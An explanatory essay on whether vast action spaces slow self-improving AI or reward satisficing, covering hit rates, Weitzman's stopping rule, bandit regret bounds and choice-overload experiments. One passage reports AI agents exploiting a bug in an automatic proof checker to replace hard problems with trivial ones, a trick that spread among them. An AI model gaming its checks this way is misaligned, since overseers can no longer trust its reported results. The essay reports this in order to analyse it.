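# Do vast action spaces slow self-improving AI, or do they reward settling for good enough?

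## What is a vast action space, and why might it matter for self-improving AI?

An agent's action space is the set of all actions it can choose from at a given decision. For a chess player, it is the set of legal moves. For an AI system that writes software, it is every program the system could write, a set so large that no physical machine could list its members. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have long studied how an agent should choose when it cannot examine every option, and much of their work concerns two ways of choosing. Maximizing means choosing the action with the highest estimated value of all those available. Satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice" that the economist Herbert Simon introduced in 1956, means accepting an action that meets a set standard, called the agent's aspiration level, without looking for a better one.

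Vast action spaces are relevant to forecasts about AI because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capability rises once AI does most AI research. Whoever designs an AI system chooses among an enormous number of possible programs, training methods and experiments. Having so many options might slow the loop, and a system inside it might do better to take the first good design it finds.

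### How fast options multiply

The rules of a board game fix its action space, and in chess and Go the list of legal moves is short enough for a patient person to read through. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Go program AlphaGo, puts a typical chess position at about 35 legal moves and a typical Go position at about 250. *Why a reachable position can have at most 218 playable moves*, an article on the chess site Lichess, gives a computer proof that no chess position that can arise in play has more than 218.

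The numbers grow much faster when one action is a sequence of smaller steps. With b options at each of d steps, there are bᵈ sequences. Text adventure games, in which the player types commands in words, are a mid-sized example. A 700-word vocabulary allows about 240 billion four-word commands. If the designer instead supplies 200 sentence templates with up to two blanks each, the count for the same game drops to about 98 million, according to *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021). Because the size of an action space depends partly on how someone chose to describe the actions, arguments based on size alone call for caution.

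A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it can choose any token in its vocabulary. Meta's Llama-3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares current models with vocabularies of about 100,000 to 250,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 (10⁵) tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens, roughly 800 English words, is one of (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

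| What the agents choose | Options at each step | Steps | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chess move | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| One Go move | 250 | 1 | 250 |
| A four-word command in a text game | 700 | 4 | about 240 billion |
| All the moves of a chess game | 35 | 80 | about 10¹²³ |
| All the moves of a Go game | 250 | 150 | about 10³⁶⁰ |
| A 1,000-token text | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ |

A player doesn't choose among all those games, because the opponent picks half the moves, whereas the writer of a text picks every token. The possible texts far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, which *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) estimates at between 10⁷⁸ and 10⁸². A machine that had checked a billion billion texts every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶. Excluding gibberish would still leave 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts if only ten tokens made sense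 at each step.

### The actions an agent actually considers

Agents generate some candidate actions and then compare those, instead of working through such lists. The proposal distribution is the set of probabilities with which an agent generates candidates, and the hit rate is the probability that one candidate from that distribution is good enough. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for what it tries, the closest term is "policy". *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) defines a policy as something that gives a probability for each action in the current situation; in a language model, the model itself is the policy. The probabilities are very uneven. Even before reinforcement learning, in the reasoning models that *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines, a small group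 of meaningful tokens has nearly all the probability for the first word of an answer.

Let p be the hit rate. If the draws are independent, the agent needs 1/p candidates on average to find a good one, and its chance of having found at least one after n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The number of possible actions appears in neither formula. A model that writes an acceptable 1,000-token program one time in ten needs ten attempts on average and has a 90% chance of succeeding within 22, even though there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of that length. If only one button on a panel of 1,000 works, an agent that presses buttons blindly and without memory needs 1,000 attempts on average. The blind agent's hit rate is the share of good actions in the space, so every useless addition lowers it. For an agent with informed proposals, a larger space slows the search only if it lowers the hit rate.

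*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the inverse of the same quantity, "samples-to-correct", which is the average number of samples needed to get a correct response. It has to be calculated separately for each problem. A model that always solves half its problems and never solves the rest has an average hit rate of 50%, but it would gain nothing from more attempts.

AlphaGo shows how good proposals can narrow a search. Its policy network, trained on moves by human experts, predicted the expert's move 57% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with about one time in 250 for a random legal move. Go has about seven times as many moves per position as chess, but AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its 5–0 win over the European champion Fan Hui than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov. Silver and colleagues credit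 both the policy network, which selected the positions to evaluate, and a second network, which evaluated them more precisely, so the result does not isolate the effect of proposals.

They also report that the original policy network was a better source of candidate moves for search than a version trained further through self-play, even though the newer version beat the original in more than 80% of games. They guess that this is because human players pick a varied set of promising moves, while the stronger network had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

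### Why an ideal agent cannot lose by gaining an option

Suppose an agent can evaluate every action instantly, without error and without using any resources. The best it can achieve is the highest value in its action space. A new action raises that maximum if it is better than all the others and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so adding actions, even a billion of them, never makes the agent worse off. This assumes that nobody else behaves differently because the new actions exist. For example, a company able to pay a ransom may attract extortion that a company unable to pay would escape. But that harm comes from other people's reactions, and it could arise as easily with two options as with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

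Apart from such reactions, having many available actions can hurt an agent only if the agent is not ideal, meaning that evaluating actions takes resources, its evaluations contain errors, or it has to learn what untried actions do.

The most obvious of these is the work of evaluating more options. Even when evaluation takes a lot of work, new options do no harm to an agent that can tell them from the old ones and skip them unexamined. They become a problem when bad new options are mixed with the good ones and the agent must do that work to tell them apart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it intractable to find the highest-valued of up to 128,000 actions at every token. This overstates the difficulty for a single token, since a language model already computes a score for its entire vocabulary at each step and can take the top one, but understates it for whole texts.

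Scoring errors can lead to bad choices even when evaluation takes no time or compute. Suppose one action is worth 10 and its score is exactly right, while a thousand others are worth 5 each and their scores err with a standard deviation of 2. By chance, about six of the thousand will score above 10. A maximizer picks the highest-scoring action and gets 5 instead of 10. Language models have a related weakness. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) found in *Overwhelmed by Choice* that the models pick the right answer less often as the list of candidates grows.

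A vast action space can also make learning harder. A system trained by reinforcement learning finds out how good an action is by trying it, and it learns almost nothing when all its attempts fail in the same way. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes how a policy that rarely succeeds tends to repeat the same failures with small variations, and so gets little signal to improve on. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models learning chess, names large action spaces and sparse feedback as causes of early collapse into repetitive behavior. One remedy is to change which actions are suggested to the system without changing the action space itself. In text adventures, *Keep CALM and Explore* (2020) trained a language model on records of human play to give the learning system a short list of plausible commands.

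"Abundance hurts" can therefore mean that an agent is slower, that it chooses worse, or that it is harder to train, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. If options take a long time to evaluate, an agent with no deadline takes longer to decide, while one with a deadline stops early and may choose worse. An agent with a quick but faulty test can be fast and wrong. A system that was very hard to train may afterwards decide quickly and well. AlphaGo's policy network learned from 30 million positions, but once trained it needed about three milliseconds to select a move. After further training by self-play, it won 85% of its games without any search against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulated games for every move.

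### Two claims about self-improving AI

Definitions of "recursive self-improvement" vary in strictness. The AI company Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says that this has not yet happened. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, apply it to any process in which AI aids its own research and development, and by that definition weak forms already exist. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, instead distinguish systems that improve against a fixed outside test from systems that also change the test. This distinction matters for claims about hit rates, because "good enough" has a stable meaning only while the standard stays fixed.

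Takeoff speed is also hard to define. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra gives the classic definition as the time from artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the human level in all areas, to superintelligence. She finds both endpoints vague and prefers to track the pace of physical technology. A report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, measures the time from when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it can automate 100%. Cotra describes a fast view, in which a feedback loop in software produces vastly superhuman AI within months of full automation, and a slow view, in which the loop also needs automated factories and chip plants and takes years.

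The first claim to test, the bottleneck claim, is that having so many possible designs holds self-improvement back because bad designs far outnumber good ones. Genewein and colleagues list the growing effort of searching through hypotheses as one reason AI research may get harder. They also note that more capable systems may come up with better hypotheses and need fewer experiments. The hit rate therefore depends on both how quickly the easy finds run out and how quickly the searcher improves. Economists use growth models to try to work out which effect is stronger.

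Evidence from Anthropic points in both directions. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. There are too many possible rewrites to try them all, but the model can run and time each attempt. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic cautions that these are not real-world training speedups. But it also reports that its staff, working with AI, now produce far more ideas than they can pursue, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. It does not say how many of the unpursued ideas were good, so its report doesn't show whether the staff lack good ideas or the capacity to test them.

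The satisficing claim, that abundance rewards agents that settle for good enough, is independent of the bottleneck claim. Both are true if good designs are rare, tests take a lot of time or compute, and the best design is only slightly better than an adequate one, because progress is then slow and searching past the first success wastes effort. Both are false if a system's proposals are usually good and tests take almost no time or compute, since it can then test a large batch quickly and keep the best. If the best design is rare but a hundred times as valuable as an adequate one, abundance may slow the work and still leave agents that settle worse off. If adequate designs are easy to find and better ones add little, settling is the better strategy even though abundance doesn't slow progress.

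### Two meanings of settling for good enough

People recommend satisficing for two unrelated reasons. One is to save search effort. The agent would take a better action if it had one, but it stops looking when the likely improvement isn't worth the effort of finding it. The other reason is safety, because satisficing limits how hard an AI system pushes to raise its score. The score is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers care about, and an action with an extreme score may achieve it by means they would reject.

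An agent may satisfice, or settle for a good enough option, to save effort or for safety. If generating and testing candidates took no effort, an agent that satisfices to save effort would have no reason to stop and would become a maximizer. An agent that satisfices for safety would still have to stop, and stopping matters most when it could easily continue. Evidence that early stopping saves effort therefore does little to show whether it makes a system safe.

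Even a system that stops once a result is good enough can still be unsafe if its test for "good enough" is flawed. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures of increasing difficulty. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected. A rule to stop at the first proof the checker accepts would not have prevented this, because the checker accepted the faked proofs.

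## When does stopping at a good-enough option beat searching for the best?

Stopping early is better when the expected gain from one more candidate is worth less than the resources needed to generate and test it. Economists and computer scientists have turned this idea into exact rules, several of which don't depend on the number of possible actions. The number does matter when good actions are extremely rare, or when the agent has no idea where to look for them.

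### Simon's case against global maximization

In the 1950s, the standard economic model of choice required a person to know every available action, know each action's consequences or at least their probabilities, and rank all possible consequences on one consistent scale. In "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people perform such computations in complex situations. He wanted a theory of choice that fits "the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms really have (quoted in Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, 2015).

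Simon proposed that people sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might consider $15,000 acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. Such agents examine actions one at a time and don't need a full list of them.

In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when the agent finds satisfactory actions easily and falls when it struggles to find any. This adjustment addresses the problems of a fixed level, which could be so low that the agent gains little by choosing the first action that passes, or so high that no action passes and the agent searches forever.

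Herbert Simon's 1956 paper, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment", describes an animal looking for food in a landscape of branching paths. Food lies at a fraction p of the junctions, and b paths leave each junction. The animal can see v moves ahead and can survive H moves without eating. Each move brings bᵛ new junctions into view, and the animal has H − v moves in which to spot food and still reach it, so it sees m = (H − v) × bᵛ junctions in time. Its risk of starving before the next meal is (1 − p)ᵐ. For example, if food lies at one junction in 10,000, ten paths leave each junction, and the animal can see three moves ahead and survive 100 moves without eating, the risk is about 1 in 16,000. The risk does not depend on the size of the landscape, and the animal never has to compare one meal with another.

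### A stopping rule that counts the cost of search

Simon left open how high the aspiration level should be. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved that problem for an agent that knows the odds. The agent faces a set of closed boxes. Opening a box costs c and reveals its value X, and the agent may stop at any time and keep the best value it has found. It knows the probability distribution of each box's value, and what it finds in one box gives it no information about the others. Weitzman assigned each box a reservation value z, which solves the equation

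c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average gain from opening the box for an agent that already holds something worth z. The gain is X − z if the box is worth more than z, and zero otherwise. The reservation value z is the value at which this average gain equals the cost of opening the box. The best policy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop once the best value found so far exceeds the reservation value of every unopened box.

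The equation involves only one box, so identical boxes have the same reservation value whether there are ten of them or a trillion. Suppose the values are uniform between 0 and 1. The average gain over z is then (1 − z)²/2, and a cost of 0.005 per box gives z = 0.9. One box in ten is worth more than 0.9, so an agent with plenty of boxes opens ten on average, at a total cost of 0.05. The value it accepts averages 0.95, which leaves 0.90 after costs. An agent that opened 1,000 boxes and kept the best would get about 0.999, at a total cost of 5. An agent that fixes the number of boxes in advance does best with 13, but is left with only 0.86 on average because it opens all 13 even when the first is excellent.

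Extra boxes help a little by making it more likely that at least one is good enough. With 20 boxes, there is a 12% chance that none is worth more than 0.9, and the agent then has to take the best of them. With 100 boxes, the chance is about 1 in 38,000, and further boxes hardly matter. Changing the cost, c, has a much larger effect. If c falls a hundredfold, to 0.00005, the reservation value rises to 0.99 and the agent opens 100 boxes on average.

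Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, give the reservation value of a box that contains either a prize u or nothing as z = u − c/p. Here c is the cost of opening the box, p is the hit rate (the probability of a prize), and c/p is the average cost of finding one prize among boxes of that kind. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per box, a hit rate of 5% gives z = 80. If the hit rate is below 1%, z is negative and the agent should not open any box, however many there are.

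Weitzman's ordering also favors long shots. A box that certainly contains 10 has a reservation value of only 9 at the same cost, so the agent opens the 5% box first, even though its average value is only 5. If the long shot fails, the agent can still open the certain box.

All of this assumes that adding boxes doesn't change what is in them. *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* (Boleslavsky and Krasteva, 2026) models markets in which sellers decide how much a shopper learns from a visit. A seller with many competitors expects that a shopper who leaves probably won't return, so it conceals whatever would prompt the shopper to keep looking. As a result, shoppers for whom searching is costly look past the first seller only in small markets. Shoppers follow a reservation-value rule throughout, so the harm comes from how sellers react to competition.

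### How many random draws are enough?

An agent that doesn't know how values are distributed cannot compute a reservation value, but it can aim for a rank. Suppose it wants an action from the top fraction q of whatever distribution it draws from, and it will tolerate a probability d of failing. The chance that n independent draws all miss the top fraction is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to d and solving for n gives

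n = ln(d) / ln(1 − q).

For the agent's best draw to have at least a 95% chance of being in the top 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so 299 draws are enough. The agent must rank the draws correctly, but it doesn't need to know where the top 1% begins.

| Target | Draws for 95% confidence | Draws for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 59 | 90 |
| Top 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Top 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
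| Top one in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| Top one in a trillion | about 3 trillion | about 4.6 trillion |

These numbers hold for a space of a thousand actions and for a space of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. But finding an action in the top 1% helps only if the actions there are good. Suppose one action in a trillion is useful and the rest are worthless. The top 1% then contains ten billion actions for every useful one, and an agent that draws 299 actions at random has about a 3 in ten billion chance of finding a useful one. Simon's adjustable aspiration level would not help, because after enough failures the level would fall until the agent accepted a worthless action.

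The fraction q refers to the agent's proposal distribution, which can be very different from the space as a whole. The best 1% of a pretrained language model's proposals may be very good, even though the best 1% of random token strings are still gibberish.

### Settling when the agent has to learn by trying

In the problems so far, one look at an action reveals its value, but often a trial gives only a noisy result and the agent has to earn rewards while it learns. Researchers study this situation as a multi-armed bandit. In each round, the agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward whose average it does not know. Regret is the total value the agent loses over time compared with always picking a reference arm, which in the ordinary version is the best arm.

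*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives an upper bound on the expected regret of Thompson sampling, a method that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the rewards so far. With A arms, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, expected regret is at most √(½ × A × T × ln A). The bound grows with the number of arms because trying one arm may reveal nothing about the others, so an agent that will accept only the best arm has to investigate all of them. If one arm gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, no method can do better than trying the arms one after another.

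The guarantee changes when the agent aims for the first arm whose average reward is within ε of the best. Lu and colleagues assume that the arms are independent draws from a common distribution, and they write p for the probability that an arm is good enough. Expected regret is then at most

√(2T × (2 + (1 + ln T)/p) × (1 + ln(1/p))) + εT.

The hit rate p has replaced the number of arms. The final term accounts for settling, since the agent may lose up to ε in every round. With a million arms whose average rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a million rounds, and ε = 0.05, the ordinary guarantee limits regret to 2.6 million. That is no help, because an agent that earned nothing would lose at most 1 million. The satisficing guarantee limits regret to about 99,000, and the limit would be the same for a trillion arms. Actual losses may be far smaller than either limit.

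*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) begins with a case in which rewards have no noise and each arm's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After t tries, the chance of having found the best of K arms is at most t/K, whereas finding an arm within ε of the top takes about 1/ε tries, regardless of K. Ordinary Thompson sampling does badly here. When the supply of arms is unlimited, some untried arm is always better than those the agent has tried, so the agent never plays the same arm twice.

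To measure the loss from this continued searching, Russo and Van Roy multiply the loss in round t by αᵗ, where α is slightly less than 1, so that earlier rounds count more. Thompson sampling then has an expected regret of 1/(2(1 − α)), and its satisficing variant has at most 1/√(1 − α). For α = 0.99, that is 50 against at most 10. For α = 0.9999, which gives later rounds much more weight, it is 5,000 against at most 100. In simulations with 250 arms and a tolerance of 0.05, the satisficing variant's losses per round also fell much faster early on, with and without noise.

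In another of their simulations, settling and generalizing across actions each raised the reward. The agents chose among 400 actions, each with two known features that affected its reward, much as a color scheme might affect an advertisement's revenue. Over 50 rounds, an agent that settled and also learned from the features earned an average of 1.21 per round. An agent that settled but treated every action as unrelated to the others earned 0.79. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which learned from the features but did not settle, earned 0.67.

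With noisy rewards, regret against a good-enough arm grows roughly like √(1/(p(1 − α))), so a tenfold drop in the hit rate p about triples it. Russo and Van Roy also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence in general. In the hard case they construct, most arms have an average reward slightly below ½, a fraction p average about ½, and a few average more but are too rare to find. The agent therefore needs many trials to tell an adequate arm from an inadequate one. If finding an adequate arm takes more than about 1/(1 − α) tries, roughly the agent's time horizon, the guarantee is no better than one that holds for any method, however poor. Settling for good enough therefore doesn't solve the problem when only one arm in a trillion is adequate.

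An agent that only has to meet a fixed threshold can keep its total expected loss below a constant, no matter how many rounds it plays. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) gives an algorithm that achieves this when at least one arm exceeds the threshold, counting as loss only the amounts by which the chosen arms fall short of it. The algorithm first runs an ordinary learning method for a while and picks at random one of the arms that the method tried. It then tests that arm repeatedly and keeps playing it for as long as a cautious estimate of its average reward stays above the threshold. If the estimate falls below, the algorithm starts again with a longer search.

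That constant, however, is roughly K/Δ, where K is the number of arms and Δ is the margin by which the best arm exceeds the threshold. Feng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. This is consistent with the guarantees that don't depend on the number of arms, because those assume that good arms turn up at a steady rate. In the worst case for a fixed threshold, only one arm in K is good, so the hit rate is 1/K.

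Feng and colleagues also analyze infinitely many arms, such as all the prices a shop could charge, provided that similar arms earn similar rewards. For an agent that adjusts m continuous settings, the unavoidable shortfall grows like 1/Δ to the power m + 1. With a margin Δ of 0.1, that is a factor of 100 for one setting and 10¹¹ for ten. Lowering the standard widens the margin and shrinks this factor quickly, so agents with many settings have a strong reason not to aim too close to the best.

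Reverdy and colleagues had earlier been more pessimistic about thresholds. They concluded that an agent that demands certainty that its arm is good enough has regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and that only an agent that accepts limited confidence, say 95%, can stop exploring. They took the logarithmic bound from a different problem, finding the k best arms. But an agent that knows the threshold can judge an arm without comparing it with any other, which is how the later algorithm keeps its shortfall constant. Their finding about limited confidence is sounder, but the number of arms still matters there, because the number of trials in their bound rises in proportion to it.

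### What an early stop gives up

The loss from settling depends on how much better the best actions are than the adequate ones. If values follow a normal distribution, the expected best of n draws rises very slowly, to roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are much more common, and the expected best grows like a power of n. The table uses a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² for any x above 1. Its mean is 2, and its expected best grows like the square root of n.

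| Draws | Expected best, normal values (standard deviations above the mean) | Expected best, heavy-tailed values (mean 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 17.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1,772 |

When the values of the options are normally distributed, an agent that stops after 100 draws instead of a million gives up 2.4 standard deviations of value and saves 99.99% of the work. With the heavy-tailed values, stopping that early loses 99% of the achievable value.

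Weitzman's rule takes this difference into account. In the uniform example, each draw cost 1% of the average value and the agent stopped after about ten draws. If a draw from the heavy-tailed distribution also costs 1% of the average, or 0.02, the reservation value is 50. Only one draw in 2,500 exceeds that, so the search takes 2,500 draws on average and costs 50. The value the agent accepts averages 100, which leaves 50 after search costs. An agent that settled for anything above 4, twice the average, would need only 16 draws on average but would end up with 7.7 after search costs, about 85% less.

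An agent therefore needs to know something about the upper tail of option values to tell whether its standard is sensible or too low. It learns little about that tail from a few dozen draws, because it probably hasn't seen the values that matter most. Noisy scores make the tail even harder to estimate.

### A cautious searcher who knows no odds

Auster and Che study an agent with no knowledge of the distribution. It faces n boxes, each containing either a prize u or nothing, and treats every arrangement of prizes as possible. It chooses the search plan that minimizes its largest possible shortfall against an oracle that knows where the prizes are. Maximizing the worst-case payoff instead would be useless, because in the worst case every box is empty, so the agent would never search.

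The most damaging arrangement for this agent has at most one prize. Removing every prize except the one that is easiest to reach leaves the oracle's payoff unchanged and can only make the agent's search longer or less successful. The agent therefore has to avoid both searching when there is nothing to find and looking in the wrong boxes first. Each additional box is another place the prize could be.

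When all boxes cost the same amount c, the agent starts searching with probability (u − c)/(u + (n − 1)c/2) if u is greater than (n + 1)c/2, and never starts if u is smaller. Auster and Che also solve a milder version, in which the agent knows that each box independently has the same chance of containing a prize but doesn't know that chance. The table shows the results of both formulas for a prize worth ten times the cost of opening a box.

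| Boxes | Chance of starting, any arrangement possible | Chance of starting, equal and independent odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 75% | 88% |
| 10 | 62% | 84% |
| 20 | 0% | 73% |
| 50 | 0% | 21% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.3% |

More options thus make a careful agent less willing to look at any of them, even though it calculates correctly and could ignore the additions. An agent that knew each box had an independent 20% chance of a prize would always start searching under Weitzman's rule, regardless of the number of boxes.

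In the first version, the belief that justifies the agent's refusal to search 20 boxes is that one of them certainly holds a prize, but that opening them in random order would cost more on average than the prize is worth. Guidance is therefore the natural remedy. Auster and Che suggest recommendations, or cost differences that make some boxes the obvious place to start. They show that an agent may search more when every box costs more to open, provided the costs differ enough to suggest an order.

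The weight this result deserves depends on whether any real agent is this ignorant and this averse to regret. The agent measures itself against an oracle that can use every new box, so each added box raises the standard of comparison whether or not it is likely to contain anything. The model is best read as an account of how having more options can harm an agent that has no useful proposal distribution, meaning not even a rough idea of which options are promising.

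### Is satisficing only maximizing with the costs counted?

An agent that follows Weitzman's rule with identical boxes behaves exactly like a satisficer. But its standard comes from maximizing expected value after search costs, so one could argue that satisficing is just maximizing with those costs included. Simon recognized this possibility in an appendix to his 1955 paper, which describes a house seller who, given the probability distribution of offers, could calculate the asking price with the highest expected return. He objected to the assumption that people have such knowledge and can do the calculation.

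The two approaches also respond differently when the cost of testing falls. When the cost per box fell a hundredfold in the uniform example, the cost-counting agent raised its standard from 0.9 to 0.99. An agent with a fixed standard of 0.9 would have searched as before, at a lower total cost. Simon's adaptive satisficer falls somewhere between the two, since its standard rises when good options are easy to find.

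A deeper problem for the view that counts the effort of searching is that working out the best standard takes effort too. An agent that counts all its effort should ask whether the calculation is worth doing, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end. At some level it has to act on a rule it has not optimized.

How much this regress matters depends on how much the agent loses by using a poor standard. In the uniform example, any standard between 0.8 and 0.95 gives the agent a net value of at least 0.875 on average, compared with 0.90 for the ideal standard. Perfecting the standard therefore gains at most 0.025, the amount deducted for five draws, so the agent can settle for a rough guess. In the heavy-tailed example, moving from a standard of 4 to the ideal 50 gains about 42, the amount deducted for more than 2,000 draws. Long deliberation would be worthwhile there,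 but the agent can know this only if it already has some idea of how heavy the tail is.

In his Nobel lecture, which Russo and Van Roy quote, Simon said that one can satisfice by finding "optimum solutions for a simplified world" or by finding "satisfactory solutions for ...". Weitzman's agent does the first, since its boxes have known odds and fixed costs. An agent that adjusts its aspiration level by trial and error does the second. Neither approach is better in general, because the first fails if the simplification leaves out something important, such as a heavy tail, and the second can lead an agent to settle on a poor standard when early experience is misleading.

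Satisficing differs most clearly from maximizing when an agent has several goals and no exchange rate between them. An engineer may need a part that is light enough, strong enough and cheap enough without being able to say how many dollars a gram is worth. Reverdy and colleagues point out that maximizing may not be well defined in such a case, but satisficing still is, because the engineer can check each design against each limit. Even counting the effort saved on search, this isn't maximizing, because there is no single quantity to maximize.

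## Do people choose worse when they have more options?

People are sometimes worse off with more options, though an ideal agent never would be. Psychologists call this choice overload, and it can leave people less satisfied, unable to decide, or with a poorer choice. Extra options hurt people in some experiments and helped in others, and the average effect across the experiments researchers had gathered by 2010 was close to zero. The number of options predicts the result poorly. It matters more whether people know what they want, how hard the options are to compare, and how much time they have.

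### Six jams or 24

In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set out either 6 or 24 exotic jams on a tasting table in an upscale California grocery store. They gave everyone who stopped a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that 60% of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one. But only 3% of the people who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

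The larger display may have attracted more people who had no intention of buying jam. Counting everyone who walked past avoids this problem, and the gap is still large. About 12 in 100 passers-by bought a jam when the table held 6, compared with about 2 in 100 when it held 24. The coupon was good for any jam of the brand, so both groups could choose from the same range at the shelf, but they had seen different numbers of jams at the table.

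Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose one chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those who chose from 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, while those who chose from 6 rated theirs 6.3. When offered a box of chocolates or money as payment for taking part, 12% of the people who had 30 options took the chocolates, compared with 48% of those who had 6. In a third study, 74% of students given six essay topics handed in an essay, compared with 60% of those given 30, and the students with six topics wrote better essays.

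Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Benjamin Scheibehenne ran the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, twice as many as in the original, and found practically no difference. Rainer Greifeneder found no difference with exotic chocolates. When retailers cut the number of products in their shops, sales sometimes rose but often fell or stayed the same.

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2009), in *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, deliberately made choice overload easy to find. They asked 80 students in Berlin whether, if they won a lottery, they would want €30 in cash or a €40 voucher for one restaurant on a list. The researchers picked the five restaurants on the short list from the favorites of students who had seen the long list of 30. Even so, 12 of the 40 students with the short list wanted a voucher, compared with 14 of the 40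 with the long list. In another experiment, participants could keep a €1 coin or give it to a charity. With 2 well-known charities on the list, 25 of 30 people gave, and with 30 charities, 28 of 30 did. The researchers found overload in only one of the conditions they tested, when they told people that they would have to justify their choice.

In a much larger study, Iyengar and colleagues analyzed data on 800,000 American employees whose company pension plans offered between 2 and 59 investment funds. Participation was highest in plans with fewer than 10 funds and lowest in plans with 59. The decisions affected employees' own savings, but the researchers didn't assign the plans at random, and companies that offer 59 funds may differ from the others in ways that also affect participation.

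### The dispute over the average

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, pooled all the experiments they could find, published or not, for a total of 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The smaller sets averaged 7 options and the larger ones 34. The researchers converted each result to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Positive values mean overload, and negative values mean people did better with more options. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one, and the jam experiment scored 0.77. The average over all 63 conditions was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12).

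The average can be near zero even when many individual effects are large, if they go in both directions. The researchers estimated that the true effects had a variance of 0.12, or a standard deviation of about 0.35. If those effects follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of such conditions cause overload of more than 0.25, and another quarter bring a benefit of more than 0.2. But a few extreme results account for much of this spread. When the researchers removed the six highest and six lowest, the share of the variation that they could not attribute to chance fell from 68% to 22%, and the average stayed at zero.

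Scheibehenne and colleagues also looked for what predicted the result. People with expertise or clear preferences benefited from larger sets. Published experiments reported effects 0.27 higher than unpublished ones, and later experiments found less overload than earlier ones, which suggests that striking early results were easier to publish. The size of the larger set made no detectable difference, nor did whether the choice was real or hypothetical.

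Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman objected that the average is not very informative, because researchers often design one condition to produce overload and another to prevent it. The pooled data include several such pairs.

| Options | Set sizes | Condition meant to prevent overload | Effect | Condition meant to cause it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | 4 and 16 | Chooser has an ideal in mind | −0.36 | No ideal in mind | 0.72 |
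| Pencils | 6 and 30 | One attribute described | −0.12 | Six attributes described | 0.81 |
| MP3 players | 6 and 30 | Four attributes described | −0.28 | Nine attributes described | 0.54 |
| Chocolates | 6 and 30 | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |

The two conditions in the first row average 0.18, but that average doesn't describe either group of choosers. The individual numbers are imprecise, though, because the samples were small, with only 21 people in each condition of the time-pressure experiment.

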